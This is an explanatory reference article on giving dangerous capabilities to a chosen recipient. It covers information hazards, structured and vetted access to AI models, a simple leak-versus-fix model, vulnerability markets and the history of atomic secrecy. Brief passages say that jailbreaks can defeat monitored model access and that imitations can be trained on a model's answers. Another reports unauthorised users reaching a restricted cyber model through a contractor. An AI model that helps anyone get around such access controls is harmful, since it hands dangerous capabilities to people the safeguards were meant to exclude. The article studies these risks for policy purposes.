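# Giving dangerous capabilities to a trusted recipient instead of everyone or no one

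## What does it mean to give a dangerous capability to one trusted party?

By the autumn of 1935 the physicist Leo Szilard had offered to give the British government his patent on a nuclear chain reaction, so that secrecy law would keep the idea from people who might misuse it. The War Office refused it that October and the Admiralty accepted it in February 1936, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

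A dangerous capability is knowledge, a tool or an AI model that lets its holder cause serious harm, though it usually has legitimate uses too. The holder can share it with everyone, with no one, or, as Szilard did, only with a chosen party. This last option is called selective disclosure. The giver is the person or organisation that holds the capability and decides who else gets it. The trusted recipient is the party or small vetted group that receives what the public does not. Atomic physicists, dealers in software flaws, virologists and, in 2026, AI companies have all considered or tried some version of this for much the same reason, which is to inform the people who could defend against the danger without also helping attackers, as publication would.

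In practice the options overlap. "Telling no one" usually means telling only the giver's own staff and contractors. For AI models, the researcher Solaiman described a gradient from fully closed through staged release, hosted access and downloadable files to fully open, with less control and more openness at each step. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises that gradient and proposes that regulators, rather than developers, run the tiers of access, so the party that decides who gets a capability may not be the one that built it. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses the term "differential access" for favouring defenders in access to AI cyber tools. Even the strictest level it describes, "deny by default", gives access to a few selected defenders.

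A leak or a rediscovery can undo selective disclosure. A leak happens when the capability reaches outsiders through the recipient, by theft, carelessness or betrayal. A rediscovery happens when someone else independently finds the same flaw, fact or capability. The head start is the time between the recipient getting the capability and attackers getting it, and much of the case for selective disclosure depends on how long it lasts.

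Software flaws illustrate the problem. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and an exploit is working code that uses a flaw to attack a system. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines zero-days a little more widely, as flaws with no public fix. Anyone holding a zero-day wants to know whether somebody else has it too. In slides on the study, Ablon defines a "collision rate" for this purpose, the percentage of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. If the rate is high, attackers will soon have the flaw even if the giver restricts it. If it is low, the recipient may be the only holder for years, and whether that is good depends on the recipient.

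### Hazardous ideas and hazardous data

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, from idea hazards, such as the thought that fission could power a bomb. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea to work out the details alone. Szilard's patent contained little more than an idea, since he had not found an element that would sustain the reaction.

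Choosing a trusted recipient does less to contain an idea than a blueprint, which can be locked up and would have to be stolen. Anyone who knows the idea can pass it on in a sentence, and others can learn it without being told. Bostrom points out that merely demonstrating that something is possible makes others more likely to try to replicate it. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work, however much the Manhattan Project kept secret.

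Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, which exists even when the facts are already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, so pointing out the potent ones shortens the search. A visible attempt at concealment can have the same effect, since it suggests that what is hidden is valuable. A company that announces that a model is too dangerous to release withholds the files but still reveals that such a model can exist and roughly what it is good at. The company could restrict the model quietly instead, but then nobody outside could ask who received it or why.

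### What changes hands

How much control the giver keeps depends heavily on what the recipient gets. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes software as both a text that people can inspect and copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can hand over the text or let people use the tool remotely. A middle option is to give the recipient a working copy of the tool that runs on their own machine.

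A giver who shares plain information, such as a method or a description of a flaw, keeps almost no control over it. Once the recipient has read it, the giver cannot watch what happens to it, stop the recipient from repeating it, or take it back. Shevlane adds that with "how-to" knowledge, there is no point at which a user knows enough for the good applications but too little for the bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the final piece of code that produces text, so users could either do nothing with it or find a substitute for the missing code online and use it in full.

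A recipient who is given a working tool, such as an exploit or the files of an AI model, doesn't have to build one. If the tool is software, the recipient can copy it as easily as a document. The giver can restrict its use with a licence key that expires, or with encryption that makes the model perform well only with a secret key. Shevlane calls this "an uphill struggle", because the software sits on somebody else's computer and the giver can't directly see how it is used. Equipment is a partial exception. Few people can duplicate a DNA synthesis machine, and Shevlane cites calls for manufacturers to build in locks on what such machines can print. Nobody can withdraw access to an open-weight model, which is an AI model whose files anyone can download and run. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, lists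 misuse of these models as particularly hard to prevent and trace.

Under supervised use, the recipient never possesses the capability but has revocable access to it, meaning use that the giver can monitor and end. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Some biological laboratories already work this way when they print DNA to order and screen the orders. With AI, the model stays on the developer's servers and users log in, so the developer can monitor queries, cap their number, change the rules and shut out anyone who breaks them.

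A vetted access programme is an AI company's scheme for giving approved users a model, or functions of a model, that the public can't use. The company can check for approval after a user has started using the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a model open to many people, with a layer that checks whether a user has passed review only when they try to use a dual-use function, meaning one with both harmful and legitimate uses.

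| What the recipient gets | Can the giver monitor it? | Can the recipient copy it? | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | No | Yes, at no cost | No |
| A working tool | Hardly, once it runs on the recipient's machine | Yes for software, with difficulty for equipment | Only while a built-in lock holds |
| Supervised use | Yes | The outputs, yes; the underlying model, only by theft or imitation | Future use, yes; past outputs, no |

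Supervised use, the last row, gives the company less control than it appears to. A jailbreak, meaning a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, can defeat the rules even while monitoring is running. A user can also train an imitation on the model's answers, and query quotas only slow this down. Revoking access prevents only future use. If an approved user has already had the model write an exploit, the exploit stays on the user's disk after the company closes the account. Because recipients can keep the information in each answer, a giver who plans to revoke access later should ask how much a recipient could extract in the first week.

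### What the recipient can do with it

Some recipients can remove the danger. A software maker who learns of a flaw can fix it, and once users have installed the fix, knowing about the flaw is of very little use, so a leak matters mainly before then. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a process based on the same logic for discoveries about what AI models can do. Finders report to a coordinator, who passes the noteworthy reports to defenders so that they have as much time as possible to respond before the public hears. This works only if a fix exists and the recipient can make it, which is true of many software flaws but generally not of a newly described pathogen, or at least not within weeks.

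A military or an intelligence agency can receive the same flaw in order to use it. The flaw is useful to the recipient only until someone fixes it, so the recipient has a reason to leave everyone who runs the software exposed, including its own country's citizens. The danger lasts as long as the secret does, and the giver has to hope that this recipient will do less harm, or more good, than the others who might have had the flaw.

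A guard holds the capability and controls who else may access it, as a repository of pathogen samples does. Shevlane suggests an AI version, a central body that would host models from many developers and decide, with expert advice, which functions each user may use. Guarding can keep a danger from spreading but doesn't reduce it, and it leaves many dangerous things protected by a single set of safeguards.

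Organisations rarely stay in one role. A government may run one agency that repairs software and another that breaks into it. A company that receives a flaw-finding AI model can repair its own code, and could in principle use the same model to find flaws in a competitor's. Roles can also shift over time through capture, in which one party gains control over decisions that another was supposed to make independently. A state that is a giver's only customer may end up steering what the giver looks for. A company can also capture a ministry that comes to depend on a model the company can switch off.

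### The claims inside "trusted"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as generally a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X. When A gives B a dangerous capability, A trusts B to use it only for the agreed purpose and to keep it from everyone else, possibly for decades. B needs both good intentions and skill at keeping secrets, which is separate from skill in virology or writing software. Well-meaning scientists can still leak the capability through a badly configured server.

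Accountability is a separate matter, and the easiest to fake. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Openness alone does not meet this definition, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. A recipient that publishes a yearly statement about its safeguards but answers to nobody who could punish it is transparent at most. Bovens accepts that the prospect of judgement can deter, but treats accountability as mainly retrospective, which makes it poorly suited to a capability that nobody can recall once it is out.

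The giver needs the same scrutiny as the recipient. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who said that for many insiders access to classified information is "the chief source of their power". A giver who declares something too dangerous for the public usually also gains from being its only source, though the declaration may still be correct.

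Security engineers call a component trusted if its failure can break the security policy, and trustworthy if it will not fail. By that standard, every party that receives a dangerous capability is trusted, whether or not it is trustworthy. The *Trust* entry adds that monitoring and constraint, past some threshold, replace trust. A giver can therefore offer supervised use to parties it would never give a blueprint. Handing over the blueprint also means trusting the recipient's future staff, owners and governments, whom the giver does not know.

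### One recipient or two hundred

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, which gives chosen organisations access to its restricted model Mythos Preview to find flaws in software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 organisations. This differs greatly from Szilard's arrangement with a single recipient, the Admiralty, but only in degree. If, for illustration, each recipient independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 per cent with one recipient and about 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) with 200.

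The number of people with access is a better measure of leak risk than the number of organisations, because giving a capability to a single ministry or large company may mean giving it to thousands of people. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. David Lindner, a corporate security chief, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the 40 or so companies then involved, and that each addition made a leak more likely. His general point is sound, but this incident is poor evidence for it, because the same weakness would have existed with a single recipient. One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic itself, and the group guessed the model's location with the help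 of previously leaked information about the company's practices.

Adding recipients also has benefits. A software maker can usually repair only its own products, so a single recipient would leave most of the world's code unexamined. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities and tools. A lone recipient also has an advantage over everyone else, while 200 recipients, many of them rivals, have a smaller advantage over each other. But as the list grows, the giver vets each recipient less closely and the arrangement gradually becomes publication, with no obvious number of recipients marking the change.

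Whether giving a dangerous capability to one trusted party lowers risk is an empirical question. The answer depends partly on how soon others rediscovered what the giver withheld and how often recipients leaked it. If the recipient could remove the danger, it matters whether it did so before others obtained the capability. If the recipient could use the capability, it matters whom it could use it against and whether anyone could stop it. It also matters who was making the decisions a few years after the handover, and whether the original conditions still bound anyone. These outcomes need to be compared with what would have happened if the giver had published the capability or kept it secret, but each historical case shows only the option that someone chose.

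## In theory, when does telling one party do less harm than telling everyone or no one?

The simple model below compares all three options. It is this reference's own illustration, and it uses made-up rates to show how its parts relate.

Suppose the giver has found something dangerous, such as a software flaw, that attackers don't yet have. Attackers find it on their own at a rate of r a month. If r is 0.1, they have roughly a 10 per cent chance of finding it in any given month and need ten months on average. If the giver tells a trusted recipient, the recipient may leak it, at a rate of k a month, so attackers then get it at the combined rate a = r + k. Meanwhile the recipient tries to remove the danger and succeeds at a rate of f a month. M is any harm the recipient itself does with the capability.

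If the giver tells everyone, attackers have the capability on the first day, and everyone else starts fixing on the same day. The model sets the loss from this at 100. If attackers get the capability later by another route, the model assumes that everyone learns of it then and starts fixing, so the loss is again 100. What matters is therefore the chance that attackers get the capability within 24 months, while it still works:

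- Telling everyone costs 100.
- Telling no one costs 100(1 − e^(−24r)).
- Telling one party costs 100 · a/(a + f) · (1 − e^(−24(a + f))) + M.

In the last formula, a/(a + f) is the chance that attackers beat the recipient if the race runs until one side finishes. The factor after it accounts for the chance that neither side has finished by month 24. With k at 0.02, the formula gives very different results in three cases.

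| Case | r | f | Telling no one | Telling one party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are close, and the recipient can fix it | 0.1 | 0.2 | 91 | 37.5 + M |
| Attackers are far off, and the recipient can fix it | 0.005 | 0.2 | 11 | 11 + M |
| Attackers are close, and the recipient doesn't fix it | 0.1 | 0 | 91 | 94 + M |

In the first case, attackers will probably find the capability within two years anyway, so silence mostly postpones the harm. The recipient needs five months on average to remove the danger, attackers need a little over eight to obtain the capability, and the recipient finishes first about five times in eight. Telling one party is the best option as long as M stays below about 53. Leaks hardly matter here. If M is zero, silence becomes the better choice only if the recipient leaks within about two weeks on average.

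In the second case, attackers would need almost 17 years on average to find the capability. In any month, the recipient is four times as likely to leak it as attackers are to find it. That extra danger cancels out the benefit of the fix, so telling one party and telling no one do equal harm over 24 months. Any harm by the recipient would make telling no one the better choice. Over one year, telling one party does more harm than telling no one (10 against 6), but over five years it does less (11 against 26), because a fix is permanent and without one attackers could find the capability in any month.

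In the third case, the handover gives attackers a second route to the capability without removing the first, so it is no better than telling no one, however low the leak rate. The giver could justify it only if the recipient did enough good with the capability to make M negative, which is roughly the argument for giving a weapon to one's own government.

### When publishing is better

In this model, publishing never does less harm than silence, because the harm from silence can't exceed 100. This assumes that attackers give themselves away. In reality, a criminal who finds a flaw may use it quietly for months while nobody works on a fix. If the harm from a quiet discovery were a little over 110 instead of 100, silence in the first case would be worse than publication. Telling one party, with M at zero, would do less harm than publication until that figure reached about 267.

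*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes, without equations, the factors that determine whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. For attackers, the factors are whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. For defenders, the same two factors matter, along with how many more people would work on a solution, whether a solution exists and how hard it is to spread.

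Shevlane and Dafoe think it is reasonable to publish a software flaw once the maker has had time to prepare, because makers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically, and attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. As a counterexample, they cite a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's whole lock system. Knowledge of nuclear engineering hardly helps defenders, since a centrifuge blueprint, for example, doesn't help them build better bunkers.

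Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They reasoned that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are on average harder to patch than software, though some remedy will exist in many cases. This reasoning fits the text and voice generators of 2020 better than a model that finds software flaws, because software makers can patch those flaws. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, asked how AI would change each, and found no single answer.

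Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another research group will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. In the model's terms, a giver should count attackers' own discoveries in r but leave out other researchers' publications. Otherwise every group could publish because it expected the others to, and their shared assumption that r was high would make it high.

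### How fast the recipient can fix things

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey 2026) uses a mathematical model much like the one above, with random waiting times for attackers and defenders, to compare ways of releasing an AI model. Withholding an AI model also delays the defenders who don't receive it. If well-resourced attackers can get a substitute, by theft or by using a foreign model, sooner than ordinary defenders can, restriction gives those attackers an advantage. In the paper's baseline, getting a substitute takes these attackers about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. Opportunistic attackers have few substitutes, so release helps them most. Each of the four policies compared, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, is best for some values of the inputs, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine which to choose.

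A common plan is to give chosen defenders a head start and then release the model to everyone. Commey points out that the defenders get an exclusive head start only if they put their protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. A short window can be too short even for a good recipient. With the rates from the first case above and a public release after three months, the recipient would have only about a 39 per cent chance of finishing in time. Commey leaves out leaks by the chosen defenders, which k represents here.

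*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues more firmly for telling defenders first. In its game, an AI company decides when each side gets a new model, and then a defender and an attacker race to patch or exploit a set of flaws. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only a working exploit. The attacker keeps this advantage whether both sides get the model or neither does. Only early access for the defender improves its position relative to the attacker. The reasoning seems sound, but the estimates of how much each model helps came from a panel of language models, so they are weak evidence of how large that improvement would be.

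Their game also shows that a fix doesn't remove the risk as completely as f suggests. Once a patch is released, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and then attack anyone who hasn't yet updated. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, cites earlier research that found that attacks rose in the short run after both disclosure and the release of a patch. The model leaves out this second race, between attackers and users installing the patch.

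f is also unlikely to stay constant. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats flaws as jobs in a queue, handled by a limited number of people and systems. If findings arrive faster than the recipient can handle them, the queue grows and each fix takes longer. A giver who hands over a thousand flaws at once may cause this slowdown. In the first case above, cutting f from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the harm from telling one party from 37.5 to 69, not counting M.

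Secrecy can slow the recipient too. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) cites a 2010 study in which disclosure led software makers to release patches sooner, presumably because delay then harmed them more. A recipient who knows that nobody else has been told can put the work off. In computer security, the usual solution is to tell the maker first and set a date for telling everyone. Landolt and colleagues summarise earlier economic work in which the best deadline is long enough for the maker to write a patch and short enough to make it hurry. In practice, 90 days became the norm. Setting a deadline combines telling one party with telling everyone, and it works only where a patch is possible.

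### Recipients who leak on purpose

In the model, leaks happen by chance. Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, describe a recipient that profits from them. They compare a firm that buys reports of flaws and shares them with paying subscribers against a public body that pays nothing for reports and warns every user for free. A well-meaning finder and a hacker compete to find a single flaw, and each decides how much effort to make. Users differ in how much they would lose in an attack. The firm has no competitors and sets the finder's reward and the subscription fee to maximise its profit.

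Once its subscribers are safe, the firm gains by publishing the flaw without safeguards. Hackers then attack everyone else, which makes a subscription worth more and lets the firm charge more. Kannan and Telang's formulas imply that only a third of users subscribe at the most profitable fee. They found that users are almost always worse off with this firm than with the free public body. This can be true even when the public body does nothing because nobody volunteers any reports to it.

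The result depends on what counts as a loss. The finder's reward reduces attack damage somewhat by drawing the finder into the race and discouraging the hacker. With the values behind the paper's charts and no voluntary reports, the formulas give attack damage of about 11.9 with the leaking firm and 13.9 without it. Users are still worse off with the firm because they also pay about 7.1 in fees. Counting the finder's reward instead of the fees also favours having no firm, with a loss of 13.9 compared with 15.7 with the firm. In this example, then, the leaks don't make attacks worse than they would have been with no firm, but they cancel much of the good the firm could have done and let it charge more.

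If regulation stops the leaks, the firm does better than the free public body only when few people would report flaws voluntarily. The best arrangement in the model is a public body that pays finders and warns everyone. Kannan and Telang had little evidence that real firms leaked on purpose, though they noted that a firm that did so would have faced no legal liability at the time. They also assumed that attacks happen instantly. Still, the incentive to leak is plausible wherever a recipient sells protection against the danger it is told about, and a giver can check whether a recipient sells such protection before handing anything over.

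### Recipients who would rather not fix it

Some recipients can fix a flaw but choose not to. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models two rival states that use the same software. A state that finds a flaw can stockpile it for a future attack or tell the maker, who fixes it for both. Neither state knows whether the other found the flaw first.

If only one state holds the flaw, it gains 1 and its rival loses 1. If both hold it, the gain and loss cancel out. As long as the flaw stays secret, each state also loses between 0 and 1 because the unfixed flaw exposes its society to crime and general insecurity. If either state tells the maker, both score zero.

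If two states are evenly matched and the social cost is 0.2, each scores 0 when both always tell the maker. But a state that expects its rival to tell can raise its expected score to 0.2 by stockpiling. If both stockpile, each has an expected score of -0.2, and a state that switched to telling on its own would lower its expected score to -0.3. So both keep stockpiling, although both would be better off if neither did.

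Moore and colleagues found that an outcome where both states tell is stable only at the maximum social cost of 1. When the social cost is above a third, at least one state tells, and if the states are unevenly matched, it is usually the weaker one. In a second game, where the states use the flaw to attack, mutual defence is never stable. A higher chance of rediscovery makes telling more attractive in both games, because a state is less likely to be the only one holding the flaw. The chance of rediscovery for real software is disputed.

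These games are simple, with only two players, attacks that always succeed and patches that work immediately. But they suggest that a giver who hands a flaw to a military agency should expect the third case in the table, with f near zero, unless something other than the agency's own interest pushes it to tell the maker. Good intentions towards the giver's country don't change this, because a state in the game stockpiles to gain an advantage over its rival.

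### The most optimistic giver decides

All of this assumes one giver making one decision, but several people often know about the same discovery, and any of them could disclose it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that disclosure will then happen too often, even if everyone who could disclose it cares only about the common good. Each person judges the value of disclosure with some error, and disclosure happens if even one person thinks it worthwhile, so the most optimistic judgment determines the outcome.

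In one model, each person's estimate of the value of disclosure is the true value plus a random error. Suppose disclosure is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The holders can pool what they know, though that may spread the information they are worried about. They can each set a higher bar for acting. On the paper's assumptions, one of four holders should act only if they estimate the value to be above 1, while a lone holder would act on any estimate above zero. They can also leave the decision to a vote, an existing institution or even an arbitrarily chosen member, such as the tallest, since any rule that stops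 the most optimistic person from deciding alone will help.

The curse also applies to private handovers. One of the paper's examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first told no one. He never published the idea, but when war broke out he feared a German bomb and decided on his own to tell colleagues. By the paper's account, this started the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

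Someone choosing a private recipient also has more to get wrong than someone deciding whether to publish, because they have to judge the recipient as well as the discovery. If they compare several candidates and pick the one who seems most trustworthy, they will tend to pick someone they have overrated.

The harm from handovers can also accumulate, whereas a second publication changes little after the first. If five people hold a discovery and each has a 16 per cent chance of handing it over, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least two of them will, possibly to rival governments. Every recipient can then pass it on, so each handover increases the number of people who might be optimistic enough to publish. Revocable access reduces the problem because the giver can correct some mistakes by ending it.

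There are good objections to relying too heavily on the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that people who defied the consensus have often done great good, and that deference already holds back too many of them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may favor such people, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as an awkward case for their principle. The post adds that where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, people already understand the harm and well-meaning individuals play a minor part, though Rotblat is a counterexample.

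In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions usually keep the problem in check. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule can safely send it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangerous ones. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, which lack such checks. Many dangerous capabilities fall into all three groups.

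The curse requires shared goals, so it describes an honest giver who is too hopeful about the recipient, but not one who sells to the highest bidder or simply favours one country. Suppose the honest giver expects the recipient to need five months on average for a fix, but the recipient really needs twenty. In the first case in the table, telling one party still beats telling no one, by 69 to 91, as long as M is below about 21. In the second case, the giver expects a loss of 11 either way, but telling one party really leads to a loss of 28, while telling no one still leads to 11.

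## What happened when atomic scientists chose which governments to tell?

Leo Szilard offered his idea in good faith, but at first few people wanted it. In September 1933, a few months after leaving Nazi Germany, he thought of a way to release the energy in atoms on a large scale. A neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, has no electric charge and so can easily enter other nuclei. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of the two could set off the same reaction in another nucleus, and the reaction would keep growing. Szilard explained in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he wanted his patent kept secret because he had read an H. G. Wells novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities.

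The War Office considered the offer with some care, and its research department at Woolwich let Szilard explain his ideas in full on 27 September 1935. On 8 October Coombes (1935), the Director of Artillery, wrote to Szilard's representatives that there appeared to be "no reason to keep the specification secret". The Admiralty took the patent in February 1936, paid nothing for it and kept it secret until 1949.

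The War Office was probably right. The historian Alex Wellerstein went through the patent on his blog, Restricted Data, and found no bomb in it, and not really a reactor either, although the Nuclear Weapon Archive calls it a patent on the atomic bomb. One of Szilard's examples passes neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium in a chain that never grows, and it depends on bound pairs of neutrons, which were hypothetical at the time. Wellerstein concludes that the patent revealed nothing of practical use, let alone military use. An early draft mentioned uranium and thorium as suitably unstable elements, which was much closer to the truth, but Szilard cut that passage.

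The patent that the Admiralty kept secret could therefore hardly have helped anyone build a weapon. Secrecy didn't contain the basic idea either, since the Soviet physicist Lev Landau independently thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1934, as Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Szilard also hoped that officials would take enough interest to fund experiments, Wellerstein says in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014). They didn't, and on 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. Within weeks he learned that the German chemist Otto Hahn had discovered fission, and on 26 January 1939 he cancelled the withdrawal by telegram.

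### A pact among physicists

In fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus into two smaller ones. Szilard saw at once that the fragments ought to release spare neutrons, which could make uranium the element he had been looking for. Hahn had published his discovery, so every physicist in Germany could read about it, but they might not yet know whether fission released spare neutrons, or how many. This time Szilard chose the physicists of Britain, France and the United States as his recipients. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, proposing that they discuss the question privately and publish nothing if the neutrons were found.

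Szilard's colleagues disagreed about the odds of a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi pressed him, Fermi put the chance at 10 per cent. Rabi replied that this was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard and Fermi both thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming that it would happen.

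On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an experiment that took one afternoon. They and Fermi's group sent papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal to delay publication. Fermi wanted to publish, but gave way when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. Then Joliot's group reported the same discovery in *Nature*, and Fermi decided that further silence made no sense. Szilard still wanted to withhold their results. He argued that Joliot would eventually have to agree to secrecy, because the Americans could read his results while he learned none of theirs.

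George Pegram, the head of the physics department, eventually decided to publish the Columbia results. Rabi had told him there was no point in hiding them because a physicist in Illinois already knew them. Rabi thought the results had leaked, but Szilard himself had told the physicist, under a pledge of secrecy.

One laboratory was enough to end the pact, as we would expect from the unilateralist's curse. The pact probably couldn't have gained much time anyway. Ord writes that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another once they knew about fission. On 22 April Joliot's group published a neutron count high enough for a chain reaction. A week later Germany held a secret meeting on fission, and its war office started a secret project immediately afterwards. The French papers may well have prompted this, but German physicists could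 also have had the idea themselves.

The campaign had more effect on later discoveries. Wellerstein credits it with the first serious system for reviewing physics papers on security grounds, which the government later absorbed. In 1940 Fermi measured how few neutrons graphite absorbs, which mattered because a reactor needs a material like graphite to slow its neutrons. Szilard asked him to keep the number secret and Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side. German physicists had measured graphite incorrectly, ruled it out and never discovered the mistake. They had to rely on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

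This looks like the campaign's best result, but the evidence is weak. Ord reports that Soviet physicists published the correct finding about graphite in the *Physical Review* that same year. The Germans apparently didn't notice it, so one more paper might not have corrected their mistake. The silence also alerted Soviet scientists, who saw that the names of prominent American physicists had disappeared from the journals and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

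### Getting Washington to listen

While the physicists were arguing about publication, they also approached the United States Navy. Soon after the neutron experiment, Eugene Wigner arranged for Fermi to meet a Navy committee in Washington. Fermi explained the possibilities with his usual caution. The only result was that Ross Gunn, a Navy adviser, telephoned a colleague to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist. In July Szilard asked Gunn for money to speed up the experiments. Gunn answered that the Navy had almost no way to support such research but would appreciate hearing about any interesting results.

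By then Szilard and Wigner were also worried that Germany might buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Szilard remembered that Albert Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so he and Wigner drove to Long Island to ask Einstein for help. They first planned to send a letter to a Belgian minister, with a copy to the State Department in case it objected. Then Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, offered to take a letter to President Roosevelt in person. Szilard drafted the letter, dated 2 August 1939, and Einstein signed it. Sachs delivered it in October.

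Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, an Army officer told the physicists that morale, not weapons, wins wars. The committee promised $6,000 for graphite, and the money arrived the following spring. From the end of June 1939 until then, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on whether natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction.

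In February 1940 Szilard used his only leverage, the threat of publication. He sent the *Physical Review* a paper describing how to set up a chain reaction in graphite and uranium, and asked the editor to delay it. Einstein then wrote to Sachs that the paper would appear unless somebody held it up. The committee met again and asked Szilard to defer publication. He did, which left him with little to bargain with. In June Briggs dissolved an advisory group that included Szilard, Fermi and Wigner, because he feared that Congress would object if the project failed and the advice had come from people who weren't long-standing American citizens. In November Columbia put Szilard on its payroll under a government contract, at $4,000 a year.

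The Einstein letter may not have mattered much. Wellerstein points out that the committee paid for feasibility studies and had no programme to build a bomb, and he thinks some other part of the government would soon have formed a similar body. By 1941 American officials had concluded that reactors were probably feasible but that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort, and Britain then changed their minds.

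### Britain tells the United States

Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had something much more dangerous to give than Szilard's patent. A bomb needs a critical mass, which is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In May 1939 a colleague of Joliot's had published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons with a shell to reflect neutrons back inside. In February 1940 Frisch and Peierls estimated that a pound or two would be enough if the material was nearly pure uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and the chain reaction used fast neutrons instead of slow ones.

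They described this in a secret memorandum to the British government and published nothing. The government set up the MAUD committee to examine the idea. In its July 1941 report, the committee estimated that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. Ord considers this estimate close enough for practical planning, although the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and exploded with a force of about 13,000 tons.

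Britain sent the report to Washington, where Briggs filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. In two years of work, the Americans had not considered a fast-neutron bomb, and a slow-neutron bomb would have fizzled. Oliphant explained the British results to several leading scientists, and the news soon convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. Bush took control of the uranium work and eventually turned it into the Manhattan Project.

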